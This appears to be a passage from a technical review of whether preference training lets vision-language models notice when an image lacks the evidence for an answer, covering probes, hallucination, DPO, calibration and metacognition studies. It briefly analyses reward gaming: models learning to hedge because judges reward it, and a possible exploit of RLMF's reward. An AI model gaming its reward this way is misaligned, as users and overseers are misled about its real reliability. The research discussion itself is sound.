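Both probes and behavioral tests are needed to tell whether fine-tuning made a model say less, connected an existing signal to its answers, or created a new signal. Probes can't distinguish the first two because neither changes the signal. Behavioral tests can't distinguish the last two because d′ rises in both cases.

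The old probe can also fail on the trained model while a new one succeeds. If the base model's signal was strong, training has probably moved it to another direction. Without the third step, researchers might conclude that training had destroyed the signal.

However, a better score for the new probe doesn't prove that the model gained an ability. The probe may be detecting the trained model's decision to decline, or the base model may have had the information in a form that can't be extracted with a weighted sum. Researchers can reduce the first problem by probing layers well before the response, and the second by trying more flexible probes on the base model. Both models should also process the same text, which is easiest to ensure by probing them before either writes its first word.

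### The nearest test in a vision-language model

Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a vision-language model before and after preference training, although one may exist outside the preprint literature. This is the most direct evidence missing from the debate. Producing it would require no new training, since the four preference-trained models that Lee examined and their base model are all public.

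The closest substitute uses supervised fine-tuning. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of five labeled shapes joined by arrows. The model named a shape's color almost perfectly but did little better than chance when asked which way an arrow pointed, though probes could read the direction from its activations. A shortage of relevant training examples may be one reason for such failures. The researchers checked only LLaVA-1.5's training data, where 646 of 665,298 instruction examples described the direction of an arrow.

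They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,900 diagrams with correct answers, adding a small set of trainable weights. One version changed only the language model, and the other also changed the vision encoder.

| Question | Chance | Before training | Language model trained | Encoder trained too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of a shape | 12.5% | 95.5% | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Number of arrows leaving a shape | 20.0% | 40.6% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
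| Direction of an arrow | 50.0% | 53.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Whether a path links two shapes | 50.0% | 55.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |

New probes on the trained models gave largely the same results as the original ones, across layers and image positions. The researchers conclude that training mainly made existing signals usable. The best evidence is the version with a frozen encoder, which produced exactly the same vectors as before, yet accuracy rose on every type of question. Questions about paths are a partial exception, because accuracy on them rose by only 3 points until the encoder was also free to change. Training may have added visual information for those questions.

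Some of the improvement could come from correcting a bias. A model that answered "forward" for 99.3% of forward arrows and 91.5% of backward ones would score 53.9%, but its sensitivity (d′) would be about 1.1. An unbiased model with the same d′ would score 71%. The jump in accuracy on arrow direction could therefore have happened without any change in sensitivity, provided the model already had a signal for direction before training.

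Yoshida and colleagues point out that their probes may miss changes that are nonlinear or that come late in the computation. They also refitted the probes without testing the old ones on the trained models. Their questions concern what a diagram shows, not whether it shows enough to support an answer. The probes learned an extra label for diagrams that lacked the shape or arrow in question, but the test set contained no such diagrams.

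### Changing only the last step

A model turns its final activations into words with an output head, which gives every possible token a score. For a yes/no question, the decision depends on

score(yes) − score(no) = (w(yes) − w(no)) · h

where h is the last layer's activation vector at the final position, and each w is the head's list of weights for a token. This is a weighted sum, just like a simple probe. The head and a probe can therefore read the same vector and disagree, because they weight its entries differently.

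Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, argue that much object hallucination arises at this step. They used a black patch to cover one object in each of 500 COCO photographs of the kind used to train these models. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered that the object was present for 95.4% of the original photographs and 51.0% of the covered ones, which gives a d′ of 1.66 and a lax criterion of −0.86. In a separate test on covered photographs, probes of the last layer were right 94.9% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the model's own answers.

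The head may cause less of the gap than it appears to. The probes averaged activations over many positions, while the head reads only the final one, so some information may never have reached the head. Any classifier biased toward "no" will also be more accurate on covered photographs.

To reduce hallucinations, they retrained only the output head, about 2% of the model's parameters, to make the false parts of the model's own captions less likely while keeping correct captions likely. Hallucinations fell in both descriptions and yes/no answers, by about as much as in preference-trained models, or more. At the first word of an answer, h is identical before and after this training, so any probe of h would score the same. So a model can make fewer false claims without any change in what the network represents. The improvement could come from better weights for reading h or just from a general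 shift toward "no".

### What DPO does in text models

Text models provide the comparison that is missing for images. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. Between the first epoch and the tenth, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%, and the number of wrong answers the model gave with at least 95% probability rose from 1,630 to 2,137.

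DPO hardly changed the probes' performance. At layer 31, they separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 80.9% before DPO and 80.4% after it (d′ of 1.24 and 1.21). At the three earlier layers tested, the scores moved by at most 2.1 points. Training made the model's stated probabilities less trustworthy but left intact a signal that could have warned of the errors. Preference training therefore loosened the link between the signal and the output, which is the reverse of the connection view.

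Huang and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to the DPO loss, which always rewards a wider margin between the two responses, though less as the margin grows. A model with no relevant knowledge can still lower the loss by becoming more certain. They capped the margin for each pair so that the loss stops rewarding a wider one once the cap is reached, and they set the cap lower where the frozen copy was more uncertain. After ten epochs with the cap, accuracy was still 47.6% and confident errors had fallen to 1,480.

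They also applied the output head to earlier layers to see which word the model would have chosen there. The leading candidate had almost no advantage until the last 15% of the layers, where its lead quickly passed four points. They infer from this that a confident error gives no early warning. But their own probes reached an AUROC of about 75% halfway through the network, which suggests that there is some early warning, though not in a form that the output head uses.

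Two details weaken the comparison. The probes used 2,000 confident errors, more than Mistral-7B made before DPO, so some of the wrong answers must have come from another model. Confident errors were also most common on fairly obscure subjects, so a probe may have detected that a subject was obscure, a signal that DPO would be unlikely to change.

Other work gives mixed evidence on whether DPO moves a signal inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) probes the Olmo models for signs that they recognize a test. The probe's direction was almost the same after DPO as after the supervised training that preceded it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, or an angle of under four degrees. The direction changed more earlier in training, differing by 34 to 44 degrees between the pretrained model and the later ones. But this DPO was not aimed at test recognition.

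Fine-tuning can make a probe less accurate when it targets the property the probe measures. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used DPO to make models less toxic. When an ordinary toxicity classifier supplied the preferences, probes not used in training lost much of their accuracy on the trained model. Newly fitted probes recovered it, so training had moved the signal without erasing it. When a probe supplied the preferences instead, the probes not used in training continued to work well. DPO against hallucination also targets the property being probed, so a probe fitted before training could easily fail on the trained model for the same reason.

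DPO also acts before the network's last step. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) measures how much each of the 32 attention layers in Llama-3-8B contributes to the score gap between a desired answer and an undesired one. DPO changed these contributions by an average of 1.00, in the units of the score, and reversed the average effect of eight layers. After training, 11 layers still reduced the gap, so the model's preferences came from a new balance of opposing contributions.

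Further training can also improve the signal. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), Gemma-2-9B was trained for two more epochs on 1,000 correct text continuations. The F1 score of a probe for unsupported statements then rose from 0.75 to 0.89, although the model had been given no examples labeled as hallucinations. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), fine-tuning a small number of weights had less consistent effects. Hallucination probes improved on one set of trivia questions but got worse on another set of factual questions. Neither study used preference pairs, but both suggest that fine-tuning can change internal signals.

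Fine-tuning can also have side effects. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a text model, features linked to hallucination overlap with those linked to refusal.

### From recalled facts to images

Much of this evidence concerns facts that a model recalls from its weights. In that setting, the question alone can indicate that an answer may be wrong. If a singer is obscure, the model risks error on every question about the singer, so detecting an unfamiliar name is a useful signal for caution.

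A question about an image is different because the same words can be answerable with one picture and unanswerable with another. "Is the left lung clear?" is just as familiar when the X-ray belongs to the wrong patient, so a signal for unfamiliar names would not help. To notice the problem, the model has to compare the question with the picture, and sometimes with other information about whose picture it should be. A blank image is closer to the text case, since the model can recognize it without considering the question.

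The later steps are more likely to carry over to vision-language models, because their language models have the same kind of output head and DPO applies the same loss to them. If DPO makes a text model more certain without improving its knowledge, it could do the same to answers about pictures. TIDE's early study also found that the internal comparison and the response can change separately. Training a model to match answers to the right images barely reduced its mirages until it was then trained on supervised examples of declining to answer.

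The text results therefore make it plausible that preference training changes how a vision-language model uses a signal that evidence is missing. They can't show that the model has such a signal when it is given the wrong X-ray, which is the harder part of the claim.

### Choosing preference pairs by internal features

If the base model already represents which claims an image supports, developers could use that information to train it. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, using the base model's features to choose the better of two responses.

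One study sought to avoid AI judges because they tend to reward cautious wording. When the researchers added phrases such as "appears to be" and some filler to 96 responses without changing the claims, the average score from each of three judges rose. In a large set of judge-labeled pairs, the preferred responses had 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones of similar length. After DPO on such pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before. Preferences like these can teach a model to express doubt without improving its sense of what is doubtful.

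Their alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary that Hasanov and colleagues used for steering. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it has 20,480 features at the middle layer. Only image tokens can activate 30% of them, only text tokens can activate another 30%, and both can activate the rest. A further loss encourages each shared feature to respond to the same content in a picture as in text about it, such as a zebra and the word "zebra". The score for a response uses only the shared features:

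grounding = shared features active in both response and image ÷ shared features active in response

If a response activates 200 shared features and the image activates 150 of those, the score is 0.75. Mentioning a bottle that is not in the picture should lower the score, because the response activates features for bottles and the image does not. Hedging should have little effect, since it mostly activates text-only features. For each prompt, the researchers sampled two responses and marked the one with the higher score as preferred.

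In one version of the experiment, the responses came from 12 other models. In the other, the model being trained wrote them itself.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER | Responses with a hallucination | Object recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 35.6% | 51.8% |
| Other models' responses, judge's labels | 32.7% | 54.3% |
| Other models' responses, feature labels | 17.2% | 48.0% |
| Own responses, judge's labels | 28.7% | 50.8% |
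| Own responses, feature labels | 23.8% | 51.0% |

When the training pairs used other models' responses, part of the improvement came from the trained model writing less. The preferred response was the shorter one in 76% of those pairs, and the median difference in length was 52%. When the model wrote both responses, these figures fell to 59% and 14%, and object recall stayed within a point of its original level. The result is even clearer for InternVL3-8B trained on its own responses. The share of its responses with a hallucination fell from 62.4% to 45.4%, while recall went from 71.2% to 71.1%. Lee's comparison at equal recall would probably show that little of that drop came from stopping early, because recall barely fell.

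Liang and colleagues also took more than 2,000 correct captions and replaced one object in each with an object not in the picture, keeping length and style the same. The score from LLaVA-1.5-7B's features identified the correct caption in 94.3% of pairs when the replacement was random and in 88.4% when it was plausible for the scene. A judge identified it in 81.6% and 79.3%, respectively. Since each pair is a forced choice, the feature score's accuracies correspond to a d′ of 2.2 and 1.7. The features come from the model's middle layer before DPO, so the model could already distinguish many true captions from false ones at that layer.

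The other check matched object coverage. It compared two models trained on other models' responses, one with feature labels and one with the judge's labels, on 442 AMBER images for which both had named exactly the same real objects. The model with feature labels hallucinated in 15.8% of its responses, and the model with the judge's labels in 31.7%. This control is weaker than it seems. False objects tend to come late in a caption, so a model that stops just after its last real object will do better even if it is no better at recognizing objects. The comparison also leaves out the model before DPO.

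The most useful result for the connection view comes from the experiment with the model's own responses. Both the responses and the activations used to make the labels came from the model before DPO. The only other source of information about the pictures was the feature dictionary, which the researchers had trained on image-based conversations. DPO on those labels reduced false claims with almost no loss of recall, so the model probably already had much of the information it needed. That information concerned objects in relevant photographs, though, not whether a photograph was missing or wrong.

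Liang and colleagues report no comparison of the features before and after DPO, but a method for making one exists. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) compare language models before and after they learn to process images. They start with a feature dictionary for the original language model, continue training it on the vision-language model's activations, and measure how far each feature's direction has turned. They then remove individual features to see which abilities get worse. Removing the features most closely tied to spatial relations lowered accuracy on those relations by 10% to 15% on average but barely affected accuracy on general questions about images.

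The same procedure could compare a vision-language model before and after preference training. If a feature for missing evidence had the same direction in both models, but removing it affected abstention only in the trained model, training would have connected an existing signal to abstention. If the base model had no matching feature, and other probes couldn't find the information there either, there would be a much stronger case that training had created a new ability.

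## Whether stated confidence follows what was seen

A model that can abstain only has to decide whether to answer each question. Perceptual metacognition requires more, because objects can be more or less visible. Confidence should be high for a cup in plain view, lower for one half hidden behind a vase, and lowest for a smudge that might be a cup. At each level of visibility, confidence should also tend to be lower when the answer is wrong. Psychologists have tried to train this ability in people, and their experiments show that a change in average confidence can easily be mistaken for better judgment.

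### Training people to judge their own perception

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) asked 61 people to judge which of two images had brighter lines and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The program adjusted the brightness so that everyone stayed near 75% correct. Over eight training sessions, 29 participants earned points for confidence ratings that matched their accuracy. The other 32 earned points for the level of difficulty they reached.

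The researchers converted the four ratings into probabilities p of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and scored each one as

score = 1 − (correct − p)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score requires a 4 for every right answer and a 1 for every wrong one. But people can do fairly well without telling the two apart. At 75% correct, someone who always chooses 2 averages 0.64, and someone who always chooses 3 averages 0.81.

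After training, the first group's confidence ratings scored higher, including on unfamiliar images and on a memory task the group had not practiced. Their average confidence rose sharply, and so did their metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′ divided by d′). The gain in efficiency is the evidence for a real improvement, because when Carpenter and colleagues simulated simply shifting the pre-training ratings upward, the score rose but efficiency fell.

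In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data and found that most of the change came too early to be the result of practice. Confidence jumped within the first few trials of the first training session. From that session to the last, the trained group's efficiency improved no more than the control group's.

When training began, participants also started earning points, and the meaning of the scale changed for the trained group. At first, a rating of 1 meant very low confidence, which in a choice between two images is a guess with a 50% chance of being right. Under the scoring rule, 1 meant certainty of being wrong. People rarely feel that in such a task, so they had good reason to use mostly 3 and 4. Rouy and colleagues suggest that relying on two ratings could also raise measured efficiency, because two levels are easier to apply consistently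 than four. Carpenter's simulation did not include that possibility.

They then repeated the training with points in every session and a scale that always ran from 50% to 100%. Efficiency did not improve, and the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. The replication had only 18 participants, and the researchers compared them with Carpenter's original control group. The new group also started with somewhat higher efficiency, which may have left less room to improve. So the original training clearly changed how people used the scale, but the evidence that it improved their judgment is weak.

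A larger study supports the same conclusion. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev gave about half of 518 people feedback after every trial of a perceptual task. The feedback reduced their bias but did not change their perceptual or metacognitive sensitivity.

Metacognitive sensitivity can improve in other ways, though. In *Think twice*, people rated their confidence twice and had to change their rating the second time. The average of the two ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than the first rating alone. People evidently had information about their accuracy that they did not fully express in their first rating. The connection view proposes something similar for models.

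### Measuring confidence in a vision-language model

A similar test on a vision-language model needs an answer and a confidence value for each question. Researchers can ask the model to state a probability, or they can use the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. The assigned probability is of limited use for studying metacognition because, in a yes/no question, the same difference between two scores determines both the answer and its probability. If those scores follow the usual signal detection model, meta-d′ will equal d′ almost automatically. A stated probability is a separate response, so it can lose information that the answer used.

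A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. One common summary is the Brier score, the average of (correct − p)², where p is the stated confidence and lower scores are better. To find meta-d′, researchers count how often the model uses each confidence level for right and wrong "yes" answers and right and wrong "no" answers. They then search for the d′ at which an ideal observer would produce the same pattern.

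A hypothetical model answers 100 yes/no questions about objects and gets 70 right, with no bias toward either answer, so its d′ is 1.05. Before training, it states 95% confidence every time. One kind of training teaches it to state 70% every time. Another teaches it to state 80% for 50 of its answers, 40 of them right, and 60% for the other 50, 30 of them right.

| | Average confidence, right answers | Average confidence, wrong answers | Average confidence, all answers | Brier score | meta-d′ |
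|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Always 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| 80% or 60% | 71% | 67% | 70% | 0.20 | 1.0 |

Both kinds of training make the model's average confidence match its accuracy, but after the first kind, its confidence still can't help a user decide which answers to check. After the second, the model's confidence carries nearly all the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ could give using two confidence levels. The Brier score falls by 0.06 when average confidence becomes accurate, but by only another 0.01 when confidence also begins to separate right answers from wrong ones.

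Researchers need to check calibration at each level of blur, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out over a whole test. Suppose half the pictures are clear and the model is right about 85% of them, while the rest are blurred and it is right about 55%. A model that always states 70% is calibrated over the whole test, but its confidence is 15 points too low for clear pictures and 15 points too high for blurred ones.

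If the model instead states 85% for every clear picture and 55% for every blurred one, it is calibrated at both levels. Across the whole test, a random right answer also has higher confidence than a random wrong one 68% of the time, counting ties as half. But among equally blurred pictures, confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The model has only recognized blur, which a simple sharpness filter could also do. TIDE's trained model declined more pictures as they became blurrier, possibly for the same reason. Calculating meta-d′ separately for each level of blur would show whether a model can also tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

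People's confidence doesn't always match how well they perceive either. Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, showed 15 people tilted stripes in visual noise. Halving the contrast of both the stripes and the noise lowered confidence but had no reliable effect on discrimination accuracy (d′). *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence* found that more variable evidence lowered people's confidence mainly by making them more cautious overall, rather than worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A test of a model could likewise lower contrast without changing the model's accuracy. If confidence still dropped, it would be following the picture's appearance rather than the model's chance of being right.

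When researchers compare a model before and after preference training, the two versions should also have similar accuracy. Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures of metacognition and found that many depend strongly on how well people do the underlying task. Researchers could adapt Carpenter's adjustment of brightness by choosing the amount of blur separately for each version of the model, so that both are right 75% of the time.

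With the image removed, the right level of confidence depends on the question. On a balanced set of yes/no questions with no clues in the wording, it is 50%. But if 95% of school buses are yellow, a model without the image can correctly be 95% confident that a school bus is yellow. That confidence is well calibrated, though the model saw nothing. Calibration alone can't show that confidence comes from perception. Researchers have to compare confidence with and without the image, and check that the difference matches what the image adds.

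### Rewarding accurate self-judgment

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RLMF, that closely parallels Carpenter's feedback. RLMF rewards a model partly for predicting its own performance. It trains language models on written questions, so its results are not evidence about perception, but researchers could apply the same idea to images.

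RLMF aims for faithful calibration, which means that the confidence a model states should match its internal confidence. It estimates internal confidence by sampling the model several times and measuring how consistently it gives the same answer. Factual calibration instead compares confidence with accuracy. A model that says "Lyon" in nine samples out of ten is faithful if it states 90% confidence, even if the answer is wrong.

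In training, the model writes several responses to each question, with a confidence value for every sentence. For each response, the researchers calculate the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the internal one. They also ask the model to predict that share. The quality of the prediction is

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response is more faithful than the average for its question, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its reward signal by 1 + Z. If the actual share is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 makes the multiplier 1.99, and a prediction of 0.2 makes it 1.64. Separate rewards for accuracy and factual calibration discourage the model from giving up correctness to become faithful.

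Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning and made models better at assessing their own performance. But the formula requires little self-assessment, because squared error again gives most of the credit for predicting the average. If the actual share varies between 0.6 and 1, a model that always predicts 0.8 never gets a multiplier below 1.96, out of a maximum of 2. The extra reward also goes to the response, not to the prediction about it, so the model could earn more by writing responses whose faithfulness is easy to predict.

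Faithfulness alone would be the wrong target for images. A model given no picture may answer "yellow" in all ten samples, so stating near-certainty would be faithful. If the model also described the bus, its answer would be a mirage despite being faithful. A perceptual version of this target would have to compare samples given the right image, a degraded image and no image, and reward the model for predicting how its accuracy changes.

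### Penalizing certainty when the image is masked

*Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly uses the comparison between seeing and not seeing. Its method, VIGIL, processes each training example twice, with the same image in the sequence both times. In the second pass, a mask prevents the text tokens from attending to the image tokens in any layer.

The paper calls this reinforcement learning, though the loss is DPO with one added term:

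L(added) = −log σ( r(seeing) − r(blind) )

Here r is the DPO score of the preferred response, and the frozen copy gets the same mask in the blind pass. Like VIGIL, *mDPO* keeps the response fixed and changes the visual input, but it uses a degraded picture instead of a mask. VIGIL also shrinks the added term when the response already has very different probabilities in the two passes. The term keeps 90% of its weight if the log probabilities differ by 0.1, and 4% if they differ by 2.

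A model can lower the added loss while becoming less confident in both passes, as long as its confidence falls more in the blind pass. Suppose the preferred response starts with a probability of 0.8 in both passes, so that the added loss is 0.69. Halving both probabilities leaves the loss at 0.69, because only the difference between the two scores matters. With β at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.49 if the seeing probability stays at 0.8 and the blind one falls to 0.008, but it drops by the same amount if they fall to 0.4 and 0.004. The ordinary DPO term doesn't prevent this general drop in confidence either, since it too depends only on a margin.

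Xiao and colleagues measured two quantities on questions where the image matters most. Information gain is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response is with the image than with the mask. Blind entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers with the mask.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Information gain | Blind entropy | POPE adversarial (F1) | Objects located correctly |
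|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1.2 | 0.45 | 80.5 | 45.2% |
| With DPO | 2.1 | 0.65 | 82.8 | 44.8% |
| With VIGIL | 7.2 | 1.88 | 86.9 | 49.5% |

Information gain could not have risen if confidence had dropped equally in both passes, so the results rule out that shortcut. The model also became better at finding the object a phrase describes, although its training included no object locations. On POPE's random questions, VIGIL beat DPO by 9.3 points where answers depended most on the image and by 0.7 points where they depended least. These gains suggest the model makes better use of images when it has them.

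The tests don't show what happened to the model's confidence when it could see the image. The paper reports no entropy for that pass, and accuracy depends only on which answer is most probable. A model whose confidence in every answer fell from 99% to 60% would have the same accuracy. The tests also don't compare confidence in right and wrong answers, so neither calibration nor meta-d′ can be calculated for VIGIL.

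The mask also differs from what happens in ordinary use. A user may forget to attach a photograph or send a blurred one, but no user blocks attention inside the network. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the mask with black, blurred or shuffled images during training, adversarial POPE scores were 1.0 to 2.2 points lower. They did not test whether a model trained with the mask becomes less certain when given one of those images. In TIDE's experiments, a model trained on black rectangles learned to recognize them but still gave mirages for wrong images. Similarly, a model trained with VIGIL could be less certain only when the mask is applied.

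A model can also be too uncertain without the image. In the school bus example, a model that sees perfectly and knows how common yellow buses are has an average information gain of 0.20. It can exceed that only if its color probabilities are wrong when it can't see. Putting just 60% on "yellow", for instance, raises the gain to 0.53 but makes the model underconfident that a bus is yellow. VIGIL's added term has no target that depends on how predictable the answer is from the question alone, so it keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two passes beyond what correct probabilities would produce, though less strongly as the gap grows.
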